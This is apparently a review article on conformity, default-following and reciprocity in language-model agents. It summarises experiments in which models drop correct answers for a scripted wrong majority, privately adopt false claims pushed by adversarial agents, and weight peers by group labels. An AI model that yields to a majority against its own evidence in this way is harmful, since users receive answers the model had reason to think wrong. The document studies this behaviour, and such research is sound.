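# Conformity, default-following and reciprocity in language-model agents

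## Background: simple social rules and the environments they fit

Psychologists have long studied conformity, default-following and reciprocity as patterns of social behaviour in people, and researchers now also measure them in language-model agents. A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, run in a loop in which it receives a description of a situation, outputs an action and receives the result. Conformity means changing one's answer to match a group's. Default-following means keeping the option that takes effect unless the chooser changes it. Reciprocity means basing one's next move on the partner's earlier moves.

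People often conform, follow defaults and reciprocate in everyday life. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a visitor to a Wimbledon tennis match who has heard of neither player and bets on the one most other people bet on. An agent conforms in a similar way when it drops its own answer to a quiz question for one that five other agents gave. A driver follows a default by taking the insurance policy already ticked on a form, and an agent does so by leaving the preselected delivery option unchanged when it fills in an online order for its user. *Moral Satisficing* (Gigerenzer, 2010) illustrates reciprocity with a wife and husband who each start out kind and then copy what the other did last. An agent that trades repeatedly with the same partner may likewise deal fairly until the partner cheats, then cheat in the next round.

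One school of psychology holds that people who conform, follow defaults or reciprocate are using simple rules that often work well. It is much less clear whether this description also fits language-model agents.

### Rules that leave information out

The school goes back to Herbert Simon's criticism of the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his options, ranks every outcome and computes the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing him with a kind of rationality that real organisms could manage with the information and computing power they have. His example is a person selling a house who receives offers one at a time, settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon also tried the idea on chess. Sixteen moves from the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but by searching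 only for clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines.

Simon named this kind of choice satisficing, and the wider view became known as bounded rationality. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes two options open to every practical decision-maker. They can simplify the problem until the optimum is computable, or keep more of the real situation in view and accept a decision that is good enough. Simon later compared behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the computing ability of the actor as the other, to show that neither explains behaviour alone. Gigerenzer makes this passage central to his own account.

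A heuristic, in this tradition, is a simple decision rule that uses little of the available information. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, open with a medical rule that ignores most of the measurements a hospital could take and gets the patient treated sooner. Speed is the obvious gain. The more surprising claim is that leaving information out can also make a decision more accurate, and Gigerenzer and Brighton explain it with a standard result from statistics:

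total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

Suppose a learning method infers a pattern from each of many samples from the same source. Bias is the gap between the true pattern and the average of the inferred ones. Variance is how widely the inferred patterns scatter around that average, and noise is randomness in the data that no method can remove. A flexible method has little bias but high variance, because it also fits the random features of each sample. In one simulation with 30 noisy observations of a cubic curve, a quadratic predicted new points better than a tenth-degree polynomial, even though only the latter can match a cubic.

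Investing is a less artificial case. Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared the rule "divide your money equally among the N options" with 14 optimising models that each had ten years of stock data to learn from. None of the models earned consistently better returns than the rule. Gigerenzer reports that with 50 options, the optimising model would need about 500 years of data to do better. So whether the simple rule does better depends on the environment, in this case the length of the record. Ecological rationality is the view that a heuristic is rational to the degree that it fits the structure of its environment.

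According to their critics, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave heuristics a worse reputation. From the 1970s, their "heuristics and biases" programme compared people's judgments with the laws of logic and probability and treated departures as errors to overcome. Gigerenzer and Brighton grant that the programme always allowed for good heuristics, but object that its researchers designed virtually every experiment to show a violation. On Gigerenzer's account, Kahneman regards heuristics as second-best substitutes for an optimisation that people could in principle perform. The dispute has since reached AI research. In *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent*, Fu and Sridharan (2026) build a household assistant around simple heuristics. They side with Gigerenzer and argue that the "heuristics and biases" interpretation departs from what Simon meant.

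Both camps accept that a rule of thumb can fail, but they judge failure by different standards. If someone drops a well-founded answer because the rest of the group disagrees, a Kahneman-style experimenter works out what the evidence supports and records a bias. Gigerenzer would first ask how often the group is right in the places where this person usually meets such groups. A sympathetic researcher can nearly always imagine some environment in which a mistake would have been sensible, so Gigerenzer's approach is useful only if the researcher names the environment beforehand.

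Gigerenzer and Brighton also criticize one-word explanations. Psychologists have used "representativeness" to explain both why gamblers expect a run of reds to end and why basketball fans expect a run of hits to continue, so the word doesn't predict which expectation people will have. "Conformity" can have the same problem. It describes an outcome, whereas "do what most of your peers do" is a rule whose consequences an experimenter can check.

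### When the three rules fit

Gigerenzer and Brighton list ten heuristics and state when each is ecologically rational. Three of them match conformity, default-following and reciprocity.

| Heuristic | The rule | Ecologically rational if |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the majority | Look at what most people in your peer group do, and do the same | The environment "is stable or only changes slowly"; finding information costs a lot or takes long |
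| Default heuristic | Where an option is already set, leave it as it is | "Values of those who set defaults match those of the decision maker"; the effects of the choice are difficult to predict |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move | The others "also play tit-for-tat"; players may cooperate or defect "but not divorce" |

These conditions are less precise than the investment result. Another rule in the same list, which picks whichever of two things one recognises, has a numerical condition that recognition must point to the right answer more than half the time. The conditions for the three social rules are only verbal, and the table doesn't specify whether both halves of a condition must hold. An experimenter who wants to know if an agent's environment "fits" therefore has to decide what counts as slow change or as matching values.

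Copying what most people have settled on makes sense while the world stays as it was when they settled on it, and it saves the effort of finding out alone. Gigerenzer adds that imitation almost guarantees acceptance by the group, whether or not the majority is right. He also warns that peer influence competes with other influences. In a 2006 replication of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where an experimenter tells participants to give a stranger electric shocks, 70% were willing to go on past the 150-volt level. When a peer beside them refused to continue, 63% still went on. Because one dissenter is not a majority, the result is better evidence of the pull of authority than of the limits of imitation.

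Defaults have a large effect on whether people become organ donors. In Germany and the United States, where people must opt in, about 12% and 28% do. In France and Austria, where people are donors unless they opt out, 99.9% stay in. These countries differ in other ways, but Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein found a similar effect in an online experiment where overriding the default took no effort. Over 80% of participants ended up as donors when that was the default, and only half as many when it was not. Whether following the default serves people depends on whether it matches their values. In a European survey, 81% of Swedes said they would donate, and about 86% were potential donors. Among Danes, 69% said they would, but only about 4% were. If both peoples follow the default, most Swedes get the outcome they say they want and most Danes do not, because the two countries have different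 legal defaults.

Tit-for-tat can be understood through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more in any single round, whatever the other does, yet both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect. If the number of rounds is fixed, a player who reasons backwards from the last round, where there is no future cooperation to protect, will defect throughout. Suppose each player earns three points per round when both cooperate and one when both defect. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, while two players who reason backwards earn 10 each. The ban on "divorce" matters because a player who could defect and then leave would never face retaliation. Even when both players use tit-for-tat, a single defection can start an endless exchange of retaliation. Gigerenzer mentions a more patient variant,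 tit-for-two-tats, whose players retaliate only after two defections in a row.

### Two hypotheses about language models

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by giving it example answers to match, adjusting it towards answers that human or automated judges prefer, or rewarding it for finishing tasks correctly. To test how a model chooses, an experimenter writes a prompt that describes a situation, some options and often their payoffs, and asks for one option. The experimenter repeats the query many times and counts the answers, or reads off the probability that the model assigns to each option, then changes one feature (the number of peers who favour option B, for instance) and compares the results. In a repeated game, a program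 adds each round's result to the next prompt. Some experimenters also have the model write out its reasoning before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought.

An agent that gives way to a majority in an experiment may be using a working heuristic, a rule that responds to an informative cue in its environment and improves its results there. Alternatively, it may be imitating its training text, which contains many examples of people agreeing with the group, accepting default options and repaying kindness. In that case the behaviour is brittle, because the model would repeat the pattern whenever a prompt resembles such a scene, whether or not the pattern helps.

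Both ideas are plausible. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to invent thousands of small learning problems, which resembled real-world datasets in their statistics. Separate networks trained on these problems reproduced human behaviour across 15 experiments. So text evidently carries much of the structure of everyday environments, but the study does not test whether a language model uses that structure in its own choices. Fu and Sridharan cite work in which language models made inconsistent and arbitrary decisions in novel situations, though they do so to motivate a rival design. It is also disputed whether ecological rationality can apply at all to a system fitted to text, but experiments can already test the two hypotheses against each other.

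A working heuristic should weaken as its cue becomes less informative. People showed this pattern in an experiment by Rüdiger Pohl, which Gigerenzer and Brighton describe. Recognising a Swiss city's name is a good guide to its population but a useless guide to its distance from the centre of the country, and 89% of participants relied on recognition for population, compared with 54% for distance. Psychologists still disagree about how many people decide by such rules in general. An agent with a working heuristic should move further towards nine reliable peers than towards nine that guess, and should give up a default once it learns that a seller with opposed interests chose it. Brittle imitation should produce much the same shift in every case, because the situations look the same.

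Rewording is a harder test to run cleanly. Framing is the wording, labels or story around a choice whose payoffs stay the same. If an agent's rule responds to payoffs and to a partner's conduct, swapping the option labels or turning a business deal into a football match should not change its choices. An agent that only imitates people should drift, since each new wording resembles different human text. But calling the partner a "competitor" hints at what the partner will do, and a sensible player may react to the hint. People also respond to simple cues, and Gigerenzer notes that a white coat can be enough to trigger obedience. The most useful rewordings for this test are those that carry no information.

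To test whether a behaviour benefits an agent in a given environment, an experimenter has to compare it with an alternative in the same setting, such as always keeping the first answer. A good score alone is weak evidence, because an agent that copies the majority blindly will do well wherever majorities are usually right. The experimenter must therefore also include settings where majorities are wrong. What counts as a benefit matters as well. People gain from being accepted by a group, but when a user has asked an agent for a correct answer, its agreement with other agents brings the user no such gain and may make the answer less accurate.

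The last test concerns the training that produced the behaviour. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a theory by Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto in which people learn from feedback which heuristic to use, so that success reinforces the rule as a whole. The closest equivalent in a language model is post-training that rewards results. If such training strengthens conformity or reciprocity where they improve results and weakens them where they don't, that favours the working heuristic. If the behaviour is brittle imitation, it should already be present in the base model at roughly human strength, or arise as a by-product of training towards answers that judges like. This is the least decisive of the four tests, because a base model could pick up a good rule from people who had learned it through experience, and reward training can instil a habit that fails as soon as the task changes.

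## How models yield to a majority, and what they hold in private

Most experiments on conformity in language models copy a design that the psychologist Solomon Asch used in the 1950s. Asch asked each member of a group to say which of three lines matched a reference line in length. All but one of them were actors, and on most trials the actors gave the same wrong answer before the real participant answered. The right line was obvious, but according to textbooks, participants named the wrong one on about a third of these trials. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) gives 37% as the share of participants who yielded at least once, though psychologists usually quote that number as a share of answers. Participants yielded less when the group was smaller or when someone else disagreed with the majority.

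In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for yielding to a group. Under informational influence, people follow others because the others' choices are evidence about the right answer. Under normative influence, they follow to fit in or avoid conflict. Someone who takes the group's answer as evidence should still give it in private, whereas someone who only wants to fit in or avoid conflict should go back to their own answer once the group can't hear it.

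### From line lengths to quiz questions

To adapt the design to a model, an experimenter first asks a question with nobody else in the prompt and records the answer. The experimenter then asks again with a dialogue in which several scripted peers have all chosen the same wrong option, and ends the prompt where the model's turn begins. In an example from *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model correctly names Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge, but switches to King's College after the other participants have all chosen it.

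The conformity rate is the share of trials in which a model abandons the answer it gave alone for the group's, but each team measures it differently. Zhu and colleagues count only answers that match the one the peers gave. Weng and colleagues count every question that the model answered correctly alone but incorrectly in the group, so their rate also rises when the longer prompt merely confuses the model. The difference can matter, because on two of Zhu's datasets a considerable number of answers were neither correct nor the group's.

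Weng and colleagues built BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice questions from a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and tested 11 models on it. Six scripted peers answer before the model. Some protocols also include earlier rounds of discussion (five by default) in which the peers build up a record of right or wrong answers. Nobody tells the model which answers were correct.

| Protocol | Peers in earlier rounds | Peers in final round | What the rate counts | Llama3-70B | Qwen2-72B |
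|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Guidance | no earlier rounds | right | wrong solitary answers that become right | 35.9% | 56.1% |
| Wrong Guidance | no earlier rounds | wrong | right solitary answers that become wrong | 14.7% | 28.9% |
| Trust | right | wrong | right solitary answers that become wrong | 44.4% | 30.5% |
| Doubt | wrong | right | right solitary answers that become wrong | 69.9% | 30.0% |

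A second measure, the independence rate, is the share of questions a model answers correctly on its own that it still answers correctly under both Trust and Doubt. In the Qwen2 family, it rose with model size, from 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 57.6% for the 72-billion-parameter one.

Comparing the Correct Guidance and Wrong Guidance protocols shows whether an agent accepts corrections more readily than errors. Qwen2-7B came close to copying blindly, accepting 98.7% of corrections and 95.3% of errors. Llama3.1-70B accepted few of either (12.0% and 9.2%). The two models in the table accepted corrections about twice as often as errors, as a useful rule for following peers should. They may not have been judging the peers, though, because a model is probably less sure of the answers it gets wrong, and Correct Guidance can change only those.

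The Doubt figures are harder to read as conformity. The peers are right in the final round, so a model that copied them would keep all its correct answers, yet Llama3-70B abandoned 69.9% of its correct answers even though the whole group agreed with them. This looks like distrust of peers with a bad record. Weng and colleagues report that the rate fell to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six to three, and they explain the effect of majority size by peer pressure. But in that version the other three peers had been right in the earlier rounds and were wrong in the final one. The fall may therefore reflect less distrust of a group with a mixed record, so it does not cleanly measure how group size affects yielding.

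The number of earlier rounds had a smaller effect. Llama3-70B's rate rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five under Trust, and from a little over 62% to 69.9% under Doubt. Giving more weight to peers who have been right for longer is sensible, even though it counts against the model in this experiment.

Qwen2-72B was an exception to the findings on majority size. Its conformity rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six peers disagreed with the rest. Weng and colleagues suggest that the single dissenter increased conformity, and they attribute the result to the Trust protocol, although their tables give 30.0% as the starting value for Doubt. If the protocol was Trust, the dissenter was the one peer who had been wrong in every earlier round, so its support may have counted against the right answer. Zhu and colleagues found that adding a dissenter who had no history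 and gave a different wrong answer reduced conformity, most of all in the models that conformed most.

### Confidence, difficulty and tone

Zhu and colleagues tested four families of small models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B). They first checked whether a crowded dialogue was enough to lower accuracy. Adding more scripted participants who gave randomly chosen wrong answers barely changed Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, but accuracy fell sharply when the participants all gave the same wrong answer.

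A model was less likely to yield when it was more confident in the answer it gave alone. On MMLU, confidence was measured as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. It was higher on questions where the model never yielded, however many participants there were, than on questions where it yielded at least once (p < 0.001). Llama-3-8B-Instruct also conformed more in harder subjects, with a correlation of −0.777 between its accuracy and its conformity across the 57 subjects.

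A sensible heuristic would lead a model to yield when unsure, since a group's answer is most useful to someone whose own is unreliable. But a weakly held answer is also easier for any text in the prompt to displace, whether or not the text is evidence. One of Zhu's remedies points to this second explanation. The team replaced the list of identical answers with a single sentence saying that all earlier participants had chosen option B. Conformity fell substantially, although the sentence carries the same information. The model's attention weights, which indicate how much each part of the prompt contributes to the output, were concentrated on the repeated option letters.

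All the models also conformed more when participants answered in conversational phrases ("I think it is Kings") than when they gave the bare answer, and more still when the phrases expressed certainty. Hesitant phrasing lowered conformity in Gemma2 and Llama-3 but raised it in Mistral and Qwen2. Versions post-trained to follow instructions conformed less than the base models in every family, though only slightly less for Mistral and Qwen2, so these models already tended to yield before post-training.

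Newer models also yield to a majority. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested conformed, and that ten other participants often moved them no more than five did. The distance between the group's answer and the model's own mattered much more than the group's size. Models readily adopted an answer close to their own but hardly ever adopted a very different one.

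Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, found that models differ widely in how often they yield to a majority on factual questions they can answer alone. Faced with three unanimous peers, Qwen3.5-4B gave way on 8% of questions, Gemma-4-E4B on 25%, Qwen3.6-27B on 39% and Llama-3.1-8B on 90%. In these runs the model could see its own earlier answer in the transcript. When Ni and Zou replaced that answer with the words "(answer submitted)", Qwen3.5-4B's rate rose from 8% to 89%, while Llama's fell to 71%. Weng's and Zhu's designs don't show the model its solitary answer, so rates can't be compared directly across the studies.

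### Public agreement with an assigned private belief

A conformity rate doesn't show whether a model has adopted the group's answer or is only repeating it in front of the group. Asking the model afterwards doesn't help much. When Weng and colleagues asked about 514 cases of conformity, Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of its 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in 7 of its 260. Both models may have been making up their explanations, so several 2026 studies try to measure separately what models hold in private.

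YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, looked for pluralistic ignorance, a state in which most members of a group privately reject a norm but go along with it because each assumes that the others accept it. YS wrote or generated 100 scenarios, such as a staff meeting about a compulsory return to the office, and put 20 agents in each. The prompts gave 16 of them a private objection to the policy and the other four genuine support for it. YS also told the objectors that others in the group appeared to support the policy and asked them to fit in. Before two rounds of discussion, YS asked each agent what it truly thought and assured it that nobody else could see the reply. The conformity rate is the share of objectors whose public statements a keyword scorer rated as supportive or neutral.

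All eight models conformed at high rates, from 64% for GPT-4o-mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 90%. Scenarios about social relationships produced the most conformity (96% on average), followed by workplace scenarios (90%), and political scenarios produced the least (78%). Models differed most in some of the other domains, such as education, where GPT-4o-mini conformed at 49% and Llama 3.3 70B at 99%. YS found no link between capability and conformity, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (p = 0.87). DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest models in the set, conformed at 79%, well above GPT-4o-mini, the weakest. Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that a more capable model will conform less.

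In this study, the prompt assigns each agent its private belief. Asking for that belief before the discussion confirms that the agent can repeat its prompt, but doesn't show whether it would give the same answer after hearing the others. An agent that has an objection but is instructed to fit in has to compromise, and the keyword scorer counts a neutral compromise as conformity. But when a person scored 100 of the scenarios, the conformity rate was higher than the keyword scorer's (70% against 58%), so the scoring probably doesn't exaggerate the effect.

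YS tested the influence of the instructions by removing both the description of group support and the request to fit in. Conformity then ranged from 52% to 92%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 92% to 52%, while Kimi-K2.7 hardly changed. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction. That may be too strong, because the prompt still seems to describe who backs the policy. In a scenario about petrol leaf blowers, that description already includes a warning that opposing the ban could look anti-environment. The strength of the backing also made oddly little difference. Conformity averaged 88% at the weakest of five levels of authority, where a few people had casually mentioned the policy, and was no higher when a chief executive or a government had imposed it.

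### Private change without public agreement

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, let the models rely on their own knowledge. Ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds, and in some runs one or three of them have instructions to keep asserting a particular false answer. After every round, each ordinary agent sees the recent conversation in a separate call and answers the question there, where the other agents can't see its reply. A judge model labels these private answers and what each agent said about the false claim in the chat.

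With three adversarial agents in the group, the ordinary agents privately gave the false answer on 51.6% of the turns after they had seen the false claim, but publicly endorsed it on only 19.7%. In a discussion of where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, for instance, one agent privately answered Orchies, the false option, but in the chat only asked why so many others had said Amsterdam. The gap was almost the same when the comparison included only answers and messages with nothing said in between, so it doesn't come from agents changing their answers after they spoke.

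To test whether the private answers only summarised the conversation, the team asked agents again for the answer that they themselves believed correct, and 86.4% of the false answers stayed false. Hiding which earlier messages were the agent's own made no difference. When asked what the group had concluded, agents often gave a different reply. In 13.7% of cases, an agent reported that the group had settled on the false answer while its own answer was the true one. The models could therefore distinguish their own answer from the group's, but they usually gave the false one as their own.

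Huang and colleagues describe this as the reverse of the usual finding, and it is nearly the opposite of the result in YS. Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. YS gave agents opinions in the prompt, asked them to fit in, and recorded their private views before anyone had spoken. Huang's agents mostly knew the facts at the start, were not asked to fit in, and could see the conversation when they answered in private. Huang's adversaries were also a minority of three in ten, whereas Asch's group was unanimous. Huang and colleagues point to research in which persistent minorities changed people's private judgment more than their public behaviour.

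Agents that held the true answer in private endorsed the false one on only 2.3% of their turns. This would have been more common if agents had yielded mainly to fit in, so informational influence is the better description, although the adversaries offered little besides confident repetition. Normative influence may still partly explain why agents that kept the true answer openly rejected the claim on only 61.9% of their turns. On other turns they hedged or talked about something else, as people in a free conversation might do without any pressure.

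Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the word "belief" needs care here. The agent has no way to know that its reply to the private question is confidential, because the question doesn't say so. The reply also depends on the recent conversation in the prompt. The models gave the false answer in 0.2% of cases before the discussions, and no training took place in between, so a model that "believes" the claim would presumably stop doing so if the experimenter deleted the conversation. Knowing the correct answer beforehand gave poor protection. On one set of facts, HY3 and GPT-OSS-120B both knew 85% of the answers beforehand. With three adversaries, HY3 ended up with the false answer on 25% of the facts it had known, and GPT-OSS-120B on 80%.

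### Varying the audience and reading the activations

A more direct test for normative influence keeps the peers' opinions the same and changes only who will see the agent's choice. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, did this with a question that has no right answer, whether a group should display a banana or an apple. They give the model a preference for one fruit, tell it that its peers prefer the other, and then tell it either that the ballot is secret or that everyone will see its name beside its vote. The conformity rate is the share of votes for the peers' fruit.

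Four of the six models conformed more when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to publicity alone, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. In a test of informational influence, the prompt said that the peers had seen the room and recorded its wall colour and lighting, and five models conformed more. Only Llama-3.1-8B responded to none of these changes.

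The secret and public versions differ by a single sentence, so comparing them isolates the effect of an audience better than asking a private question does. The comparison can't show that the model wants acceptance, since a model that had learned from text how people behave in meetings would produce the same votes. Each rate comes from 120 repetitions, but the team ran most of the models at settings that make the output nearly identical each time, so the repetitions provide little evidence about how the models would respond to other questions or wordings.

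Ni and Zou looked for what models hold in private by examining their internal activations. Each question has an unstated intermediate step. To complete a statement about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to work out "Spain", which nobody in the transcript mentions. The peers all assert another capital, such as Rome. As the model starts its second answer, the researchers use a technique called the Jacobian lens to translate its internal state into the words it is disposed to produce. They measure how often the intermediate step is among the top 100 words, and subtract the rate for an unrelated control name.

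Among agents that gave way, the original step was still present in three of the four models. It exceeded the control by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B and 22 in Qwen3.6-27B, but by only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. Ni and Zou also strengthened the step artificially inside agents that had yielded. At the best setting, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, against 8% when they strengthened an unrelated name. The effect was weaker in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in Gemma and Llama. So, at least in the smaller Qwen model, the route to the right answer was still usable while the model gave the wrong one.

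Ni and Zou state that a trace of this kind isn't a belief. The model may be working out the step again from the question. The step still appeared in all four models, including Llama at 25 points, when the earlier answer was hidden. A missing trace is even less informative. In a control test, a coordinator ordered agents to report a given answer whatever they believed, and the step almost vanished in three of the four models, although nobody had tried to persuade them.

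## Whether models weigh a majority by its evidential value

Conforming to a group is sometimes right, so a high conformity rate isn't necessarily a fault. To judge whether a model conforms sensibly, an experimenter has to work out how much a given majority should change the view of someone who treats it purely as evidence. This is simple to calculate if the experimenter knows how reliable the peers are and whether their errors are independent.

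### What a majority is worth

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely at the start, and a peer who answers correctly with probability q. If A is true, the peer chooses A with probability q. If B is true, the peer chooses A only by mistake, with probability 1 − q. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, a vote for A multiplies the odds on A by the ratio of these two numbers, q/(1 − q). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each independent peer who chooses A adds the same amount to the log-odds, and each peer who chooses B subtracts it:

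log-odds of A = (peers for A − peers for B) × ln(q/(1 − q))

A private clue carries the same weight as the opinion of one equally reliable peer. Suppose a doctor has to choose between two equally likely diagnoses, appendicitis and diverticulitis. The patient's symptom points to appendicitis and is right two times in three. Three colleagues, each just as reliable and judging independently, say diverticulitis. The symptom and each opinion shift the log-odds by ln 2, or about 0.69. One colleague's opinion cancels out the symptom, and the other two put diverticulitis ahead by 1.39. That gives odds of four to one, so the majority is right with probability 0.80.

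By the same sum, a model's confidence should affect whether it changes its answer. A model that is 95% sure starts with log-odds of 2.94 in its answer's favour. Four peers who are each right two times in three add 2.77 against it, and five add 3.47, so the model should keep its answer against four such peers and switch against five.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) extends the rule to questions with K options. If a peer who errs is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options, each opinion adds a further ln(K − 1). With four options, the colleague in the example would add 1.79 instead of 0.69, because independent peers seldom make the same mistake. A unanimous group in a multiple-choice test is therefore strong evidence if its members are competent and didn't copy from one another, but most conformity experiments don't give the model information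 about either condition.

### Peers who share their mistakes

Peers may rely on the same source or copy each other, and language models may have learned from much the same text. If the errors of any two peers have correlation r, then n peers count roughly as

effective number of peers = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for the effective number of votes from the variance of an average. When n yes/no votes have pairwise correlation r, their average has (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single vote, which is the variance of an average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Seven peers whose errors correlate at 0.8 therefore count as 7/5.8, or about 1.2, independent peers. Adding more peers hardly helps, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which here is 1.25.

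This is an approximation, because it matches the spread of an average rather than the weight of evidence in a unanimous vote. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates the exact weight for a case where three reports from one source agree and each report is right 65% of the time.

| Correlation between the reports | Formula | Exact weight, in independent reports |
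|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.36 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula is exact at both ends and overstates the evidence by 10% or less in between.

Real models' judgments are correlated enough to reduce the evidential value of a majority. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.36 between the errors of 21 model judges in an e-commerce labelling project, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between judges of 0.49 to 0.71 across three other datasets. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Agreement among several copies of one model should therefore move an agent less than agreement among the same number of different models.

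### When the prompt states the reliability

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, compared nine models directly with the Bayesian benchmark, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In three scenarios, the model had to choose between appendicitis and diverticulitis, judge as a lawyer whether a case would end in acquittal or conviction, or classify a start-up as an analyst, as either a venture capital or a conservative investment. Each trial gave the model one private clue and the opinions of one to three human or AI colleagues. The prompt stated how reliable the clue and the colleagues were. The model reasoned step by step, then gave a decision and a confidence between 50 and 100.

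The team then estimated how much weight the models put on each kind of signal. A weight of 1 means that a signal moved the log-odds as far as Bayes' rule requires. In some trials the private clue and a single colleague pointed in opposite directions and cancelled out, so both answers were equally good.

| | Medical | Legal | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of each signal | 66.7% | 55% | 70% |
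| Correct confidence when one option leads by one, two or three signals | 67%, 80%, 89% | 55%, 60%, 65% | 70%, 84%, 93% |
| Average stated confidence | 65.5%, 76.6%, 86.3% | 56.7%, 61.4%, 68.2% | 62.9%, 77.5%, 87.3% |
| Weight on the private clue | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Weight on each colleague | 0.66 | 1.55 | 0.71 |
| Ties in which the model followed its private clue | 54% | 40% | 61% |

The models' confidence rose with each additional signal, and when an option led by two or more signals, they chose it at least 98% of the time. They used the signals' reliability less well than their number. When an option led by one signal, they were slightly less confident in the investment scenario than in the medical one, although the investment signals were more reliable. It made no difference whether a colleague was a human or an AI.

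In the legal scenario, the weight on colleagues was well above 1 and about twice the weight on the private clue. Zhong et al. interpret this as evidence that uncertainty makes models lean on the crowd, much as normative influence does in people. But at this level of reliability, small changes in stated confidence have a large effect on the weights. A signal that is right 55% of the time should shift the log-odds by only 0.20, and a change of five percentage points in stated confidence near 50% shifts them by the same amount. A model that rounds 55% up to 60% therefore seems to give the signal twice its proper weight, whereas rounding 70% up to 75% in the investment scenario would raise the weight by only 30%. A weight of 1.55 on one colleague corresponds to a confidence of just under 58% where 55% is correct.

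Rounding doesn't explain the whole result, because it should also have inflated the weight on the private clue. The models slightly favoured their colleagues in legal ties, stating 46% confidence in the private clue on average when the correct figure was 50%. They followed their own clue in 40% of ties on average, but this varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

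Each level of reliability had its own scenario, so the design also can't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of subject matter. The models might rely on colleagues in legal cases regardless of the stated reliability, and a medical scenario with 55% reliability would have tested this. The prompts also gave the models no reason to seek approval. Bito and colleagues tested normative influence more directly by varying whether peers would see a vote.

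Kawada and Kellis found a different departure from Bayes' rule. They recorded how probable a model considered each possible answer before it saw any outside evidence, then showed it an answer from a tool or a user. Under Bayes' rule, the model's initial log-odds should carry over with a weight of 1. On arithmetic problems, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, so the models gave too little weight to their own initial beliefs, regardless of how much they trusted the source. Being able to check an answer didn't always prevent errors. On one set of logic problems, models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

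### Labels that say nothing about accuracy

Most prompts don't state how reliable the peers are, so a model has to infer it from the rest of the prompt. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tests whether models react to a peer's group as well as its answer. The study used 12 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and nine tasks, from a text version of Asch's line test to hard multi-step reasoning. Seven scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer. The conformity rate is the share of questions a model switched to the peers' answer on, out of those it got right alone.

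Without labels, the average rate was 13.3%. Each model's rate was higher on harder tasks, as a sensible heuristic would produce and as Zhu and colleagues found across exam subjects. The average rose to 16.7% when the prompt placed the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when it placed them in another group. These figures are averages over three ways of dividing the participants: by colour, by model family, and into AI assistants and humans.

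The colour labels had the largest single effect. One sentence told the model that it belonged to Group Blue and that the others belonged to Group Blue or Group Green, with no further explanation. Conformity to a unanimous Green majority was only 4.2%, and swapping the colours gave nearly the same results. People show a similar pattern on a larger scale. In a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity was 32% without group labels, 58% when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8% when it came from another group.

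Unlike colour, model family carries some information about who is right, but the models responded to it in the wrong direction. Models from the same family tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement should count for less. Yet conformity was 16.4% when the prompt described the peers as members of the model's own family and 6.9% when it described them as GPT models. An agent might reasonably distrust a family it knew to be weak, but the prompt gave no information about quality.

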